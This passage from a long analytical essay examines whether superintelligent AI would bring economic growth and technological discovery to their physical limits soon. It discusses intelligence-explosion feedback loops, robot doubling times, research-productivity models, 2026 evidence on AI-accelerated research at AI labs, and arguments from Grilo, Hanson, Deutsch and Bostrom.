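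Fast growth can be just as misleading. Output can grow rapidly without any invention, as with the self-copying robots in the first section. In another of Trammell's models, invention continues, but GDP is still a poor measure of how much people gain. Each good provides at most one unit of utility, and one good after another becomes free, as digital copies of *The Canterbury Tales* already are. People then spend their money on newer goods that are still scarce. Real GDP grows at a constant rate of 400 percent a year, compounded continuously, which multiplies it by about 55 every year. But Trammell's formulas imply that total utility after *t* years is *t* + 1/2, so it rises by only one unit a year while GDP grows exponentially.

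Measured growth may not need growing production. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2025) shows that real GDP can grow exponentially without exponential growth in the quantity, quality or variety of goods. The result assumes that new goods keep arriving, each good gets cheaper relative to newer ones as it ages, and people spend only a limited share of their money on very old goods.

Suppose that every new product enters the market at the same price, gets 2 percent cheaper each year and eventually disappears. If the sales of each product rise and fall in the same pattern, total sales and total spending stay constant. Because spending is constant while prices fall by 2 percent a year, statisticians report real growth of about 2 percent a year. After 8,100 years, official GDP would be 10^70 times as high, although factories would be making no more than before.

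This growth need not be an illusion. Horii points out that if people had only the old goods, the money they would need to be equally well off can rise as fast as GDP, or faster. An economy that introduced a million products a year would introduce only 10 billion in ten thousand years, far fewer than the number of atoms in a grain of sand. So the atom calculation limits growth in physical production and in Karnofsky's "really real" value, but it doesn't show that official GDP must stop growing.

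The same uncertainty would apply after superintelligent AI. If GDP growth fell to 1 percent, inventors might have run out of ideas, or AI might be creating new goods faster than factories could expand production. If growth rose to 30 percent, AI might be making many discoveries, or robots might be building more copies of themselves with the same technology.

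## How fast superintelligent AI would approach the limits

Premise 2 is that superintelligent AI would speed up growth so much that it would reach its limits early. Discoveries could speed up growth by getting more out of each machine, and robots could do so by building more machines. A new algorithm can spread within hours, while a factory takes months or years to build, so software and industry could reach their limits at very different times.

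### Three feedback loops

Davidson and colleagues describe three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development:

- In the software loop, AI finds better training methods, better data and other improvements that need no new hardware.
- In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC.
- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips.

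If one or more of these loops made AI progress very fast, the result would be an intelligence explosion. Effective compute could grow by an estimated 33 orders of magnitude, and the software loop alone could supply 13 of them.

### When a feedback loop accelerates

A feedback loop doesn't have to accelerate. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but the easiest improvements come first and later ones are harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a standard equation from growth economics that includes both effects:

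growth rate of *A* = *k* × *I*^λ / *A*^φ

Here *A* is the level of technology (for example, the efficiency of software), *I* is the research input, and *k* is a constant. The exponent λ determines how much progress speeds up when research input increases, and φ determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. If research input grows steadily, each doubling of it eventually yields λ/φ doublings of technology, a ratio often called *r*.

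Suppose AI does all the research on AI software and the number of chips stays the same. Doubling the software's efficiency then doubles the research input, because twice as many AI researchers can run on the same chips. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles each time research input doubles. If *r* is greater than 1, progress accelerates, with each doubling of efficiency taking less time than the one before. If *r* is exactly 1, each doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential. If *r* is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

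The table applies this to the 13 orders of magnitude by which software might improve, or about 43 doublings. It assumes that the first doubling takes a year, that λ is 1 and that *r* stays constant.

| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the previous one | Time for 43 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 1 million years |
| 0.9 | 8% longer | 330 years |
| 1 | the same | 43 years |
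| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 9 years |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 5 years |

Small differences in *r* therefore matter a great deal. In practice, *r* would fall as software approached its limits, so the last doublings would take longer than in the table.

Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate of *r* of about 0.32 for productivity in the whole American economy, from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and other economists. The same study's figures imply an *r* of about 5 for Moore's law, the long-running trend of fitting more transistors on a chip, so *r* evidently differs a great deal between fields of technology.

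In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) mentions estimates that the quality of AI algorithms has grown faster than research input, which would put *r* above 1. But laboratories were also getting far more hardware during those years, and Gundlach's experiments suggest that much of the measured gain in efficiency appears only in large models. Researchers limited to a fixed number of chips might get much less from the same effort.

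The condition is easier to meet if machines can also build more machines. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth in the whole economy then accelerates if

λ/φ + β > 1

where β is the percentage by which output rises when everything that people or machines can build increases by 1 percent. If doubling all the machines doubles output, β is 1, and even very slow technological progress makes growth accelerate. If land or some other fixed resource holds production back, β is lower. With an *r* of 0.32, it still needs to be only 0.68.

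Copying AI might produce explosive growth even without technological progress. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that hardware matching the computing power of a human brain would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. If AI running on it could replace an average worker, an economy that invested a fifth of its output would grow by more than 30 percent a year, their threshold for explosive growth. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots, and growth would fall below 30 percent at those prices if the brain performs ten times as many operations as they assume.

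### Robots that build robots

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar have tried to estimate how quickly such copying could happen in the physical world. They expect an industrial explosion to begin later than an intelligence explosion and to run more slowly, because physical work is harder to automate and building a robot takes longer than copying a program.

They suggest that AI would at first direct human workers. Giving workers better instructions, running companies better and moving people into physical work might together raise physical output about tenfold. After this one-time gain, robots would gradually replace the workers, until the robots could do everything needed to make more robots. Much later, very small machines might take over production, because small things are generally quicker to build than large ones.

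Their estimate for the robot stage is a doubling time of about a year, which they reach in two ways:

- American manufacturers produce goods each year worth roughly half as much as their factories and machines. If all of this output consisted of new factories and machines, the stock would double in about two years. AI managers might make production two to four times as fast.
- A humanoid robot that could do the work of a very productive person would earn back its own construction cost in about five months. Allowing for other costs and shortages lengthens this to about a year.

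Both calculations are very rough and use present physical technology. Manufacturers depend on mines, power stations and roads, which would also have to grow. The number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years, although people still had to build and operate them.

For premise 2, this means that chip production could grow by about 14 orders of magnitude before it used the Sun's whole output. That is 47 doublings, of which 17 would use energy collected on Earth and 30 would use energy collected in space.

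| Doubling time | Annual growth | Time for 47 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 47 years |
| 2 years | 41% | 94 years |
| 6 years | 12% | 280 years |
| 10 years | 7% | 470 years |
| 35 years | 2% | 1,600 years |

Growth could also speed up. Davidson and Hadshar think that the number of robots would double between one and five times before robots became cheap enough to double the growth rate. If the first doubling took a year and the doubling time halved after every three doublings until it reached six weeks, all 47 doublings would take about ten years. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks. Fruit flies can do so in days, but nobody knows whether a complete industrial economy could double at a similar speed.

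"Soon" can mean decades only if the doubling time averages about two years or less. Robots must be able to make every part of the production system, including the chips, without waiting for people. Most of their output must go into further expansion, although their owners might prefer to consume it. Growth must also continue at this pace in space, where nobody has yet built a factory.

If "soon" means within a small share of the future, the case that progress must stop soon hardly depends on AI speeding up growth. Even at 2 percent growth a year, energy production would reach the Sun's whole output in 1,600 years, a tiny part of a billion-year future.

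### Room for acceleration on Earth

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that a shortage of energy or land would stop explosive growth before it got going. They estimate that the sunlight reaching Earth would allow about a thousandfold increase in energy use. Towns and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5 million of the planet's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so their area could grow by nearly two orders of magnitude. Even if each unit of output always required the same amount of energy and land, the economy could grow roughly a hundredfold, which would take about 18 years at 30 percent a year.

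The same numbers support a warning in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018). Pueyo expects superintelligent AI to loosen the constraints on energy at first, but thinks a large acceleration could soon push growth to the new limits. A hundredfold increase takes fewer than seven doublings, so an economy that doubled every year would complete it in less than seven years. Waste heat would also limit energy from nuclear fusion or from solar panels in space that beamed power to Earth.

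Explosive growth could therefore begin on Earth, but the planet's limits would end it within a decade or two unless industry moved into space. Pueyo adds that machines might keep getting more capable even after their numbers stopped growing. He compares this to ecosystems in which total production has levelled off but species that can process more information replace earlier ones.

### Experiments that take time

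The usual equation implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast, which Trammell finds implausible. Two teams that do the same work produce one discovery, so extra researchers help only if they can divide a problem into different tasks, work on them at the same time and combine the results.

His example is a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. Today's engineers could not do this in ten minutes, however many worked on it, because they would have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably several times over. If a project needs 12 month-long rounds of tests, a billion AI researchers could choose the tests more wisely, but they would still need a year unless they found a way to shorten or skip some rounds.

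AI research has such bottlenecks too. Some computations in a training run have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and only faster chips or better methods can shorten the wait. Researchers can't avoid it by trying every possible model at once, because a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions even if each parameter were a single bit.

Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for whatever allows more researchers to work usefully at the same time, such as accurate simulators or software that coordinates teams of AI agents. What happens after AI automates research depends on how quickly this technology improves:

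- If it keeps up with the growth in research input, the usual condition for an explosion still applies.
- If it falls behind research input but improves faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

AI systems that do research should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start with everything the others know and can share code and results immediately. But copies also share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. He still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion. Hardly anyone has studied how quickly parallelization technology improves, though, so forecasts of the explosion's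 date omit a factor that could change it a great deal. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and measuring when additional agents stop helping.

### Technologies of unknown difficulty

Later doublings depend on technologies that nobody has built, such as a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but very little about how difficult these technologies would be to build. It recommends choosing a specific technology, stating how many AI workers there are and how fast they run, and estimating how long they would take to build it.

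Epoch AI knows of only one public study that does this. Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that its capacity could double in weeks. An older study by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg assumes less about AI. They used a 1980s design for self-copying spacecraft and a plan for taking planets apart to argue that humanity could be ready within decades to start colonizing the whole reachable universe.

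Such studies can be right about what is possible. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuel rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, but no rocket reached space for another 41 years. Faster thinking would have shortened the wait, but engineers would still have had to build and test engines, some of which would have failed. Epoch AI admits that it chose successful predictions as examples, and that a list including the failures might look much worse.

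### Tasks that people keep for themselves

People may be unable to trust AI with some tasks, or may insist on doing them themselves. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how much this could hold back an economy that had automated everything else. If humans still do a fraction *f* of all tasks, and machines do an unlimited amount of the rest, output can rise at most by a factor of

(1/*f*)^(1/(1−σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily the economy can make up for a shortage of one task with more of another. Here it lies between 0 and 1, and lower values mean substitution is harder. If people do 10 percent of tasks and σ is 1/2, output can rise a hundredfold. If they do 25 percent and σ is 1/3, it can rise only eightfold.

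Erdil and Besiroglu consider the second case too pessimistic. But even a hundredfold rise is fewer than seven doublings, far short of the 47 needed to use the Sun's whole output. An economy full of superintelligent AI could therefore remain far below the physical limits for as long as people kept a modest share of the work.

This obstacle could also disappear suddenly. If machines gradually took over the remaining tasks, each step would remove more of the bottleneck than the last, so growth might start slowly and become extremely fast by the end.

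### Regulation and voluntary restraint

Governments could restrict large training runs, require humans to supervise AI in hospitals and courts, or use copyright law to limit training data. Erdil and Besiroglu think it unlikely that such measures would prevent explosive growth for several decades. Countries that didn't go along with the restrictions would gain large economic and military advantages, and better algorithms would make powerful AI cheaper and thus harder to control. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, where international agreements have slowed proliferation but not stopped it.

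Their historical example is England, which tried to keep the machinery of the Industrial Revolution to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s it banned the export of many machines and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took machines and blueprints abroad, workers left anyway, and the government eventually gave up.

The example is weaker than it looks because England was trying to stop other countries from catching up, not to slow its own growth, and its rivals didn't help. Some of the leading AI companies now say they want to slow down. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar appeal in September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*,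 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump did not.

A temporary delay would make less difference than a lasting limit on the rate of growth. If governments held back industry for 30 years and then allowed it to double every year, it would reach the Sun's whole energy output after 77 years instead of 47. If they permanently limited growth to 7 percent a year, it would take 470 years.

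### Vinding's case for decline without an explosion

The philosopher Magnus Vinding thinks growth will most likely keep slowing down and never explode. In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, he points out that many devices are already close to their maximum efficiency. Electric motors and pumps typically turn about 90 percent of the energy they use into useful work, so they can improve by only about another 11 percent. The best solar panels convert more than 40 percent of the sunlight that reaches them, so they could become at most two and a half times as efficient. He adds that progress in chips and supercomputers has slowed, and that most economists expect lower growth in the future.

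Vinding also doubts that machines designing machines would be as revolutionary as it sounds. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who observed that Intel has long used its own chips to design better ones. Intel's growth slowed anyway. If a million times as many programmers suddenly went to work on AI software, Vinding argues, shortages of chips and energy would soon hold them back, and the task would become expanding the whole economy.

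*The future of growth* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2017) suggests that the fastest economic growth of all time may already be over. World output grew by about 5.9 percent in 1965 but 3.5 percent in 2012, although the economy had doubled three times in between. Before the 1960s, three doublings had almost always brought faster growth. If the decline mirrored the earlier rise, growth would fall to 1 percent a year by 2082 and 0.13 percent by 2992. The economy would grow almost linearly, adding about 3 trillion dollars a year in 1990 dollars, and by 2992 it would be only 32 times as large as in 2012.

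Vinding doesn't rule out an explosion. Hanson has suggested that the economy might one day double every 15 days or so, and Vinding calculates that it would then reach its limits within a century or two. That estimate allows for decades before the fast growth begins. After that, 47 doublings would take less than two years.

His point about efficiency applies to how much better a motor can get, but not to how many motors an economy can build, and the industrial explosion depends mainly on quantity. Computer chips also have far more room for improvement than motors do. Some of his evidence on hardware is out of date, since Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the amount of AI computation in the United States roughly tripled in 2025. The bottleneck argument is stronger, and Trammell's analysis makes it more precise. AI has also not yet visibly accelerated the world economy, which the IMF expects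 to grow by only about 3 percent in 2026.

### AI research in 2026

The best evidence for faster growth comes from AI research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that in October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused it.

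The estimate is quite uncertain. It relies mainly on an index that combines many benchmark tests, and for Anthropic's models this index rose 1.9 times as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, and that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods of analysis. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in other work. Outsiders cannot examine most of the best evidence, because Anthropic removed it from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to avoid helping other developers.

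Individual researchers may have gained much more than the company as a whole. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, though METR considered such polls very weak evidence. In a separate note, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding took up half of researchers' time before AI, an eightfold increase in code would raise their output by a factor of about √8, or 2.8, in a common economic model, provided the code was as good as before.

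OpenAI's figures are also mixed. According to *Research acceleration* (2026), its AI agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded 79 percent of the time when monitoring training runs but only 25 percent when writing code for the systems that run finished models. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave the agents. The Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds that frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's version of the capabilities index since August 2025. Epoch AI's estimate, which goes back to late 2024, is 14 points a year, so this index shows much less acceleration than METR found at Anthropic.

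People still supplied most of the main ideas behind OpenAI's latest models. According to the Russian report, some staff working on pretraining, the first stage of training a model, developed ideas with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one of them credited it with important insights. OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than AI at choosing which ideas to pursue, although one doubted this advantage would last long. Naam, from whom Vinding borrowed the Intel example, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on benchmarks overestimate the length of the tasks AI can complete in real research, and that the gap has been widening.

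Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) explains why faster work on some tasks may not speed up research as a whole. As agents take over the easier tasks, researchers spend more of their time on those that are hard to automate. Limited computing power could also constrain research more as other obstacles disappear.

The measurements provide little evidence about *r*, because a sudden increase in research input speeds progress up immediately whether *r* is above or below 1. The difference appears only later, when the easier improvements have been used up. Better AI then more than makes up for the greater difficulty if *r* is above 1, while progress slows again if it is below 1. A single year in which people still chose most research directions is not enough to distinguish these possibilities. METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent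 further progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) notes that METR had little confidence in this conclusion.

There is even less evidence about how fast industry would grow. A laboratory can test a new training method on computers it already owns, but robots would have to dig mines, build power plants and launch equipment into space. Data on software research cannot show whether the number of robots would double in one year or ten.

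## Whether discovery continues after resources stop growing

A civilization that had stopped adding power stations and computers could keep using the ones it had for research. Premise 3, that technological progress ends when growth ends, therefore needs its own argument.

### The argument from accumulated thinking

Vasco Grilo argued on the EA Forum on 8 July 2023, in *Will the vast majority of technological progress happen in the longterm future?*, that the vast majority of progress is very unlikely to come soon after superintelligent AI arrives. Grilo takes technological progress to result from effective thinking, meaning the amount of thinking or computation adjusted for its quality. Even a fixed number of computers adds to the total amount of thinking every year, and nearly all the thinking that will ever happen will come after superintelligent AI arrives. Grilo accepts that progress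 must fall towards zero as technology approaches physical limits.

The claim that most thinking would happen late is correct. If a civilization lasts a billion years with constant computing power, only one ten-millionth of its thinking happens in the first century. The late share would be even larger if it ran its computers slowly to save negentropy. It is less certain that most progress would also happen late. That follows if ten times as much research yields roughly ten times as much capability, but not if early research finds nearly everything.

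### Three ways capability could respond to research

An invented example shows how much depends on this step. Suppose that cumulative research, meaning all effective thinking and experiment devoted to discovery so far, grows by a factor of 10^20 between now and a century after superintelligence. Research then continues at a constant rate for a billion years, and each year adds one hundredth of the total reached at the end of that century, so cumulative research grows by a further factor of 10^7. In the table, *R* is cumulative research and starts at 1.

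| Response of capability | Level after a century | Level after a billion years | Share of the final level that comes later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic: log₁₀ *R* | 20 | 27 | 26% |
| Power: *R*^0.1 | 100 | 501 | 80% |
| Early saturation: 100*R*/(*R* + 10^18) | 99 | 100 | 1% |

In all three cases, more than 99.9999 percent of the research happens after the first century, but Grilo's conclusion is true in only one of them.

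Even there, progress would be too slow to notice. Cumulative research rises in proportion to *t*, the number of years since superintelligence, so capability rises as *t*^0.1 and its growth rate is 0.1/*t*. That is 0.1 percent a year after a century, 0.01 percent after a thousand years and 0.00001 percent after a million. Doubling capability takes 1,024 times as much research, so capability would double from its year-100 level by around year 102,000 and double again by around year 105 million.

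Counting doublings also changes the result for the power curve. It doubles 6.6 times by the end of the first century and 2.3 times afterwards, so only 26 percent of its doublings come after the first century, the same share as for the logarithmic curve.

A longer future changes the later share less than one might expect. If research continued for 100 trillion years, roughly until the last stars burn out, that share would be 38 percent on the logarithmic curve, 94 percent on the power curve, and still 1 percent if capability saturated early. A civilization that spread to other galaxies could do far more research, but groups that had lost contact would have to repeat one another's discoveries.

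### What falling research productivity implies

Economists have tried to measure how capability responds to research. In the growth equation from the previous section, if doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of discovery, capability eventually rises as cumulative research to the power *r*. They estimated *r* at 0.32 for the whole American economy. At that value, a ten-million-fold rise in cumulative research would multiply capability by about 170, so more than 99 percent of the final level would be gained during that rise.

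The estimate comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compared research effort with results in various industries, products and firms. Effort was rising substantially almost everywhere, while results per researcher were falling sharply. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A team of the original size would need about 36 years, instead of two, to make the latest doubling.

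With a constant number of researchers, this implies only that progress slows down, not that it ends. Clancy, in *What if we could automate invention*, pictures technology as a staircase on which each step takes twice as much work as the last. If the number of inventors never changes, each step also takes twice as long. If the first step takes a century, ten steps take about 100,000 years, and a billion years is enough for 23. Clancy adds that a model like this can include a maximum level of technology without changing anything that happens before inventors reach it. A civilization could therefore keep advancing for a long time without learning whether such a maximum exists.

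An article from the OECD describes a dispute over whether Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity correctly. They count it as constant only if the same effort keeps producing the same percentage gain. By that standard, plant breeders who add the same number of bushels per acre every year count as less and less productive.

American productivity has risen by about the same amount each year since 1947, while research effort has grown much faster. If effort grew by 4 percent a year, each tenfold increase took 59 years and added about 1.5 times the 1947 level to productivity. If this logarithmic relationship continued, a ten-million-fold rise in cumulative research would raise today's productivity less than fivefold, compared with 170-fold on the power curve. Both curves fit the past 70 years tolerably well, so the historical record is weak evidence for which one would hold over such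 a large increase.

Adding up research in this way also ignores the limits on parallel work that Trammell describes. Because of those limits, a short burst of research by billions of AI systems may produce fewer discoveries than its size suggests, leaving more for a slow, patient civilization to find.

Discovery also depends on equipment. The Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator ever built, is a ring 27 kilometres around. With the same magnets, a ring that reached the Planck energy, where physicists expect gravity and quantum mechanics to become inseparable, would be roughly 2,500 light years around. Such discoveries might end when resources stop growing, unless somebody found a way to make them with fewer resources.

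### Whether anyone would pay for the research

Groth and colleagues show that knowledge can rise forever as a power of time in a standard growth model with a constant population, where another economist had written that development "grinds to a halt". Knowledge rises faster than a straight line if old discoveries make new ones easier, and more slowly if the easy discoveries are made first.

This result holds only if the planner in the model does not give future welfare less weight simply because it lies in the future. Otherwise, the economy eventually moves all its researchers into production and stagnates. This happens because the gains from research shrink over time, as the power curve above shows. In year 1,000, a year of research raises output permanently by 0.01 percent. To a society that discounts the future at 1 percent a year, this gain is worth 1 percent of one year's output, so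 it would not give up more than that for the research. By year one million, a year of research would be worth only 0.001 percent of a year's output.

Progress could thus end long before discoveries ran out, because the next one wasn't worth the output given up to find it. Superintelligent AI might greatly reduce the resources that research needs, but the computers doing it could always be used for something else. Groth and colleagues also describe an exception, in which people get better at making things by making them. This kind of learning requires no loss of output, so in their model it continues without limit even in an impatient society.

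### Recipes, ingredients and records

New ideas are often combinations of old ones, and the number of possible combinations is enormous. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compares research to an agricultural station that crosses plant varieties to breed better ones. A station with 1,000 varieties has 499,500 possible pairs. Testing 1,000 crosses a year, it would need about 500 years to try them all, and every successful new variety adds about 1,000 pairs. Weitzman concludes that the ultimate limit on growth is the capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones, not a shortage of potential ideas.

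A constant number of researchers would therefore never run out of things to try, but this doesn't determine how much they would gain by trying them. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, treats each idea as a recipe whose quality is a random draw from a fixed distribution, and assumes that producers use only the best recipe found so far. After *K* trials, the chance that the next recipe beats the best so far is about 1/*K*, whatever the distribution.

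A laboratory that tests the same number of recipes every year will therefore set, on average, 1/*t* records in year *t*, or about 16 records between year 100 and year one billion. A laboratory ten times as large would set the same number, because its record at year 100 would also be ten times as hard to beat. If the number of trials rises as in the invented example, the first 10^20 trials produce about 47 records and all the later ones about 16. The later trials produce about a quarter of the total, the same share as on the logarithmic curve.

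How much each record adds depends on how common exceptionally good ideas are. The table applies Jones's formulas to the same example and adds a uniform distribution, where quality has a fixed maximum.

| Distribution of idea quality | Quality of the best idea after *K* trials | Share of the final level that comes later |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Within about 1/*K* of the maximum | Practically 0 |
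| Gompertz | Rises as log(log *K*) | 7% |
| Normal | Rises as √(log *K*) | 14% |
| Exponential | Rises as log *K* | 26% |
| Pareto, with a thick tail | Rises as *K*^0.1 | 80% |

Jones's own model gives more optimistic results because researchers add ingredients instead of testing recipes one at a time. *N* ingredients allow 2^*N* recipes, so each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes, and researchers learn the quality of every one. If the number of researchers grows exponentially, productivity does too, even if recipe quality has a thin-tailed distribution such as the normal. If a constant number of researchers add the same number of ingredients every year and quality has an exponential distribution, productivity rises by the same amount each year, so nearly all progress would come late.

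Nobody could test all those recipes, because 400 ingredients alone allow more than 10^120 of them, which exceeds Lloyd's limit on all the computation since the Big Bang. Jones replies that people can dismiss most combinations at a glance. When the economist George Akerlof heard how many recipes were possible, he reportedly asked whether most of them weren't like chicken ice cream. Chess grandmasters also find good moves without examining every line of play. But a shortcut that works for 50 ingredients may not work for 5,000, and if researchers had to test a fixed share of all recipes, progress would return to the logarithmic curve under constant computing power.

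Patent data provide some evidence about the distribution. If it had a thick tail, each record would be a large improvement, and a constant flow of patents would be enough for steady growth. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, but 186,000 in 2019. Changes in patent law explain some of the increase, but the number of breakthrough patents, which other researchers identified by analysing the text, also rose more than 20-fold over about a century. Jones thinks this supports thin tails and small improvements. If he is right, a power curve like the one in the invented example would require some way of judging recipes without testing them.

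### Replacing exhausted products

*Resetting the Innovation Clock* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2026) presents the most favourable model for late discovery. It distinguishes research, which creates new kinds of product, from development, which improves existing ones. For example, companies turned simple box cameras into sophisticated film cameras until little was left to improve. Then the digital camera arrived, with sensors and software that engineers had barely begun to develop.

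In the model, every product eventually runs out of possible improvements. Aghion and colleagues fitted the model to data on American business establishments and estimated that this takes a little over four years on average. New products replace the exhausted ones, so the economy as a whole keeps advancing. If population growth fell from 1 percent a year to zero, growth in consumption per person would fall only from 2 percent to 1.78 percent and stay there indefinitely.

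This depends on an assumption that Aghion and colleagues call crucial. A new product starts at a fixed fraction of the average quality of existing products, 87 percent in their calibration. It also leaves as much room for improvement as its predecessors did. Without the link to current quality, each replacement would start from the same low level, and average quality would eventually stop rising.

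The assumption is reasonable for American business today, since newer factories tend to be more productive than older ones, but it can't hold forever in every field. One of the paper's examples is lighting, where gas lamps gave way to incandescent bulbs and then to LEDs. No lamp can produce more than 683 lumens per watt, and the best LEDs on sale already produce about 200, so all of the LED's successors together can improve efficiency by less than a factor of four. Growth of 1.78 percent a year also can't continue forever if there is a limit to how much value one person can get from a fixed stock of matter.

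The model belongs to one of two schools of growth theory that *Endogenous Growth and Excess Variety* (Trammell, 2025) compares. "Semi-endogenous" models assume that discoveries get harder as technology advances, so steady exponential growth requires ever more researchers. In "second-wave endogenous" models, a constant population is enough. A larger population invents more kinds of goods, so the number of researchers per good doesn't change. Trammell thinks increasing difficulty explains most of the fall in research productivity, but doesn't think the evidence from Bloom and colleagues settles the dispute. They showed that particular products get harder to improve, which also happens in the model by Aghion and colleagues.

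Trammell also found that most of the second school's models imply that a society could produce unlimited output in almost no time by rapidly abandoning most of its products and concentrating all research on the few that remain. Aghion and colleagues prevent this by limiting how fast any product can improve. The fix is sensible, but models that need it are not a strong basis for predicting a billion years of exponential progress.

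### Hanson and Deutsch on an endless search

Hanson discusses the far future in *The Age of Em*, a book about an economy of emulated human minds. In a passage quoted by Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*, he says that useful innovation must end "soon" on a timescale of billions of years. He expects the search for useful devices and algorithms to reach steeply diminishing returns, much as the supply of matter does. The space of possible designs would still be effectively infinite, but useful improvements would appear astronomically more slowly. Designs for art, entertainment and social life might reach their limits a bit later.

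Grilo's conclusion is compatible with an astronomically slow rate of progress. On the power curve, capability after a billion years is growing by only one part in ten billion a year, yet 80 percent of the capability reached by then came after the first century. Hanson's point rules out fast progress in the distant future, but a very long period of slow progress could still add up to more than all the progress before it.

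The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that knowledge can grow without limit. If no law of physics forbids a transformation, he says, people can achieve it once they know how. If something always prevented it whatever people knew, that regularity would itself be a law of physics. He also argues that people can in principle understand anything that can be understood, and that each solution reveals new problems, so they will always be near the beginning of what there is to know. Deutsch distrusts forecasts of the end of discovery because nobody can know the content of ideas that don't exist yet.

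He doesn't think scarce matter would prevent this. Even in the near-vacuum between galaxies, a region the size of the solar system contains over a billion tonnes of matter, which he considers enough to support a colony of scientists. He suggests that a future civilization might learn to harness dark energy. If it could, it might think forever, more and more slowly. That would require new physics, because Krauss and Starkman's analysis implies that the total amount of thinking is finite.

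Deutsch's principle implies limits as well as possibilities. If the laws of physics forbid erasing a bit with less energy than the Landauer limit, no amount of knowledge will make it possible. The principle also has no bearing on how long discoveries take. A computer with a fixed memory can hold only so much knowledge at once, so if discovery never ended, it would eventually have to delete old explanations to make room for new ones.

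Deutsch and Hanson disagree mainly about whether new explanations will keep making large improvements possible. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson said that most of the great underlying principles of physics seemed firmly established. Relativity and quantum mechanics followed within about 30 years, and quantum mechanics later made the transistor possible. Deutsch expects such surprises to continue. In Jones's model they are ordinary draws from a fixed distribution, and inventors find the smartphone after the telephone only because the telephone is an ingredient of the smartphone. With a fixed distribution, surprises become rarer and rarer over time. The history of physics is a poor basis for choosing between these views, because physics has had few revolutions and all of them came while the scientific community was growing.

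### Bostrom's completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is that as long as research and development do not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. In this view, which is almost the reverse of premise 3, discovery continues after expansion has ended and stops only when people have all of these capabilities.

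Bostrom points out that the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be physically possible but so hard to develop that even unlimited effort would never produce it. An example would be a machine that works only with one particular sequence of 400 bits, with no way to tell whether a guess is close. Building it breaks no law of physics, but finding the sequence would take more than 10^119 attempts on average. People might also keep doing research but choose never to develop a certain technology, for example because they consider it too dangerous.

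Bostrom's conjecture has no deadline, so it is compatible with completion in a century or in a billion years. It also covers only important basic capabilities, such as curing a disease or travelling to another star. A civilization that had them all would be technologically mature, even if it kept making its spacecraft slightly lighter every million years.

### Endless mathematics and useful technology

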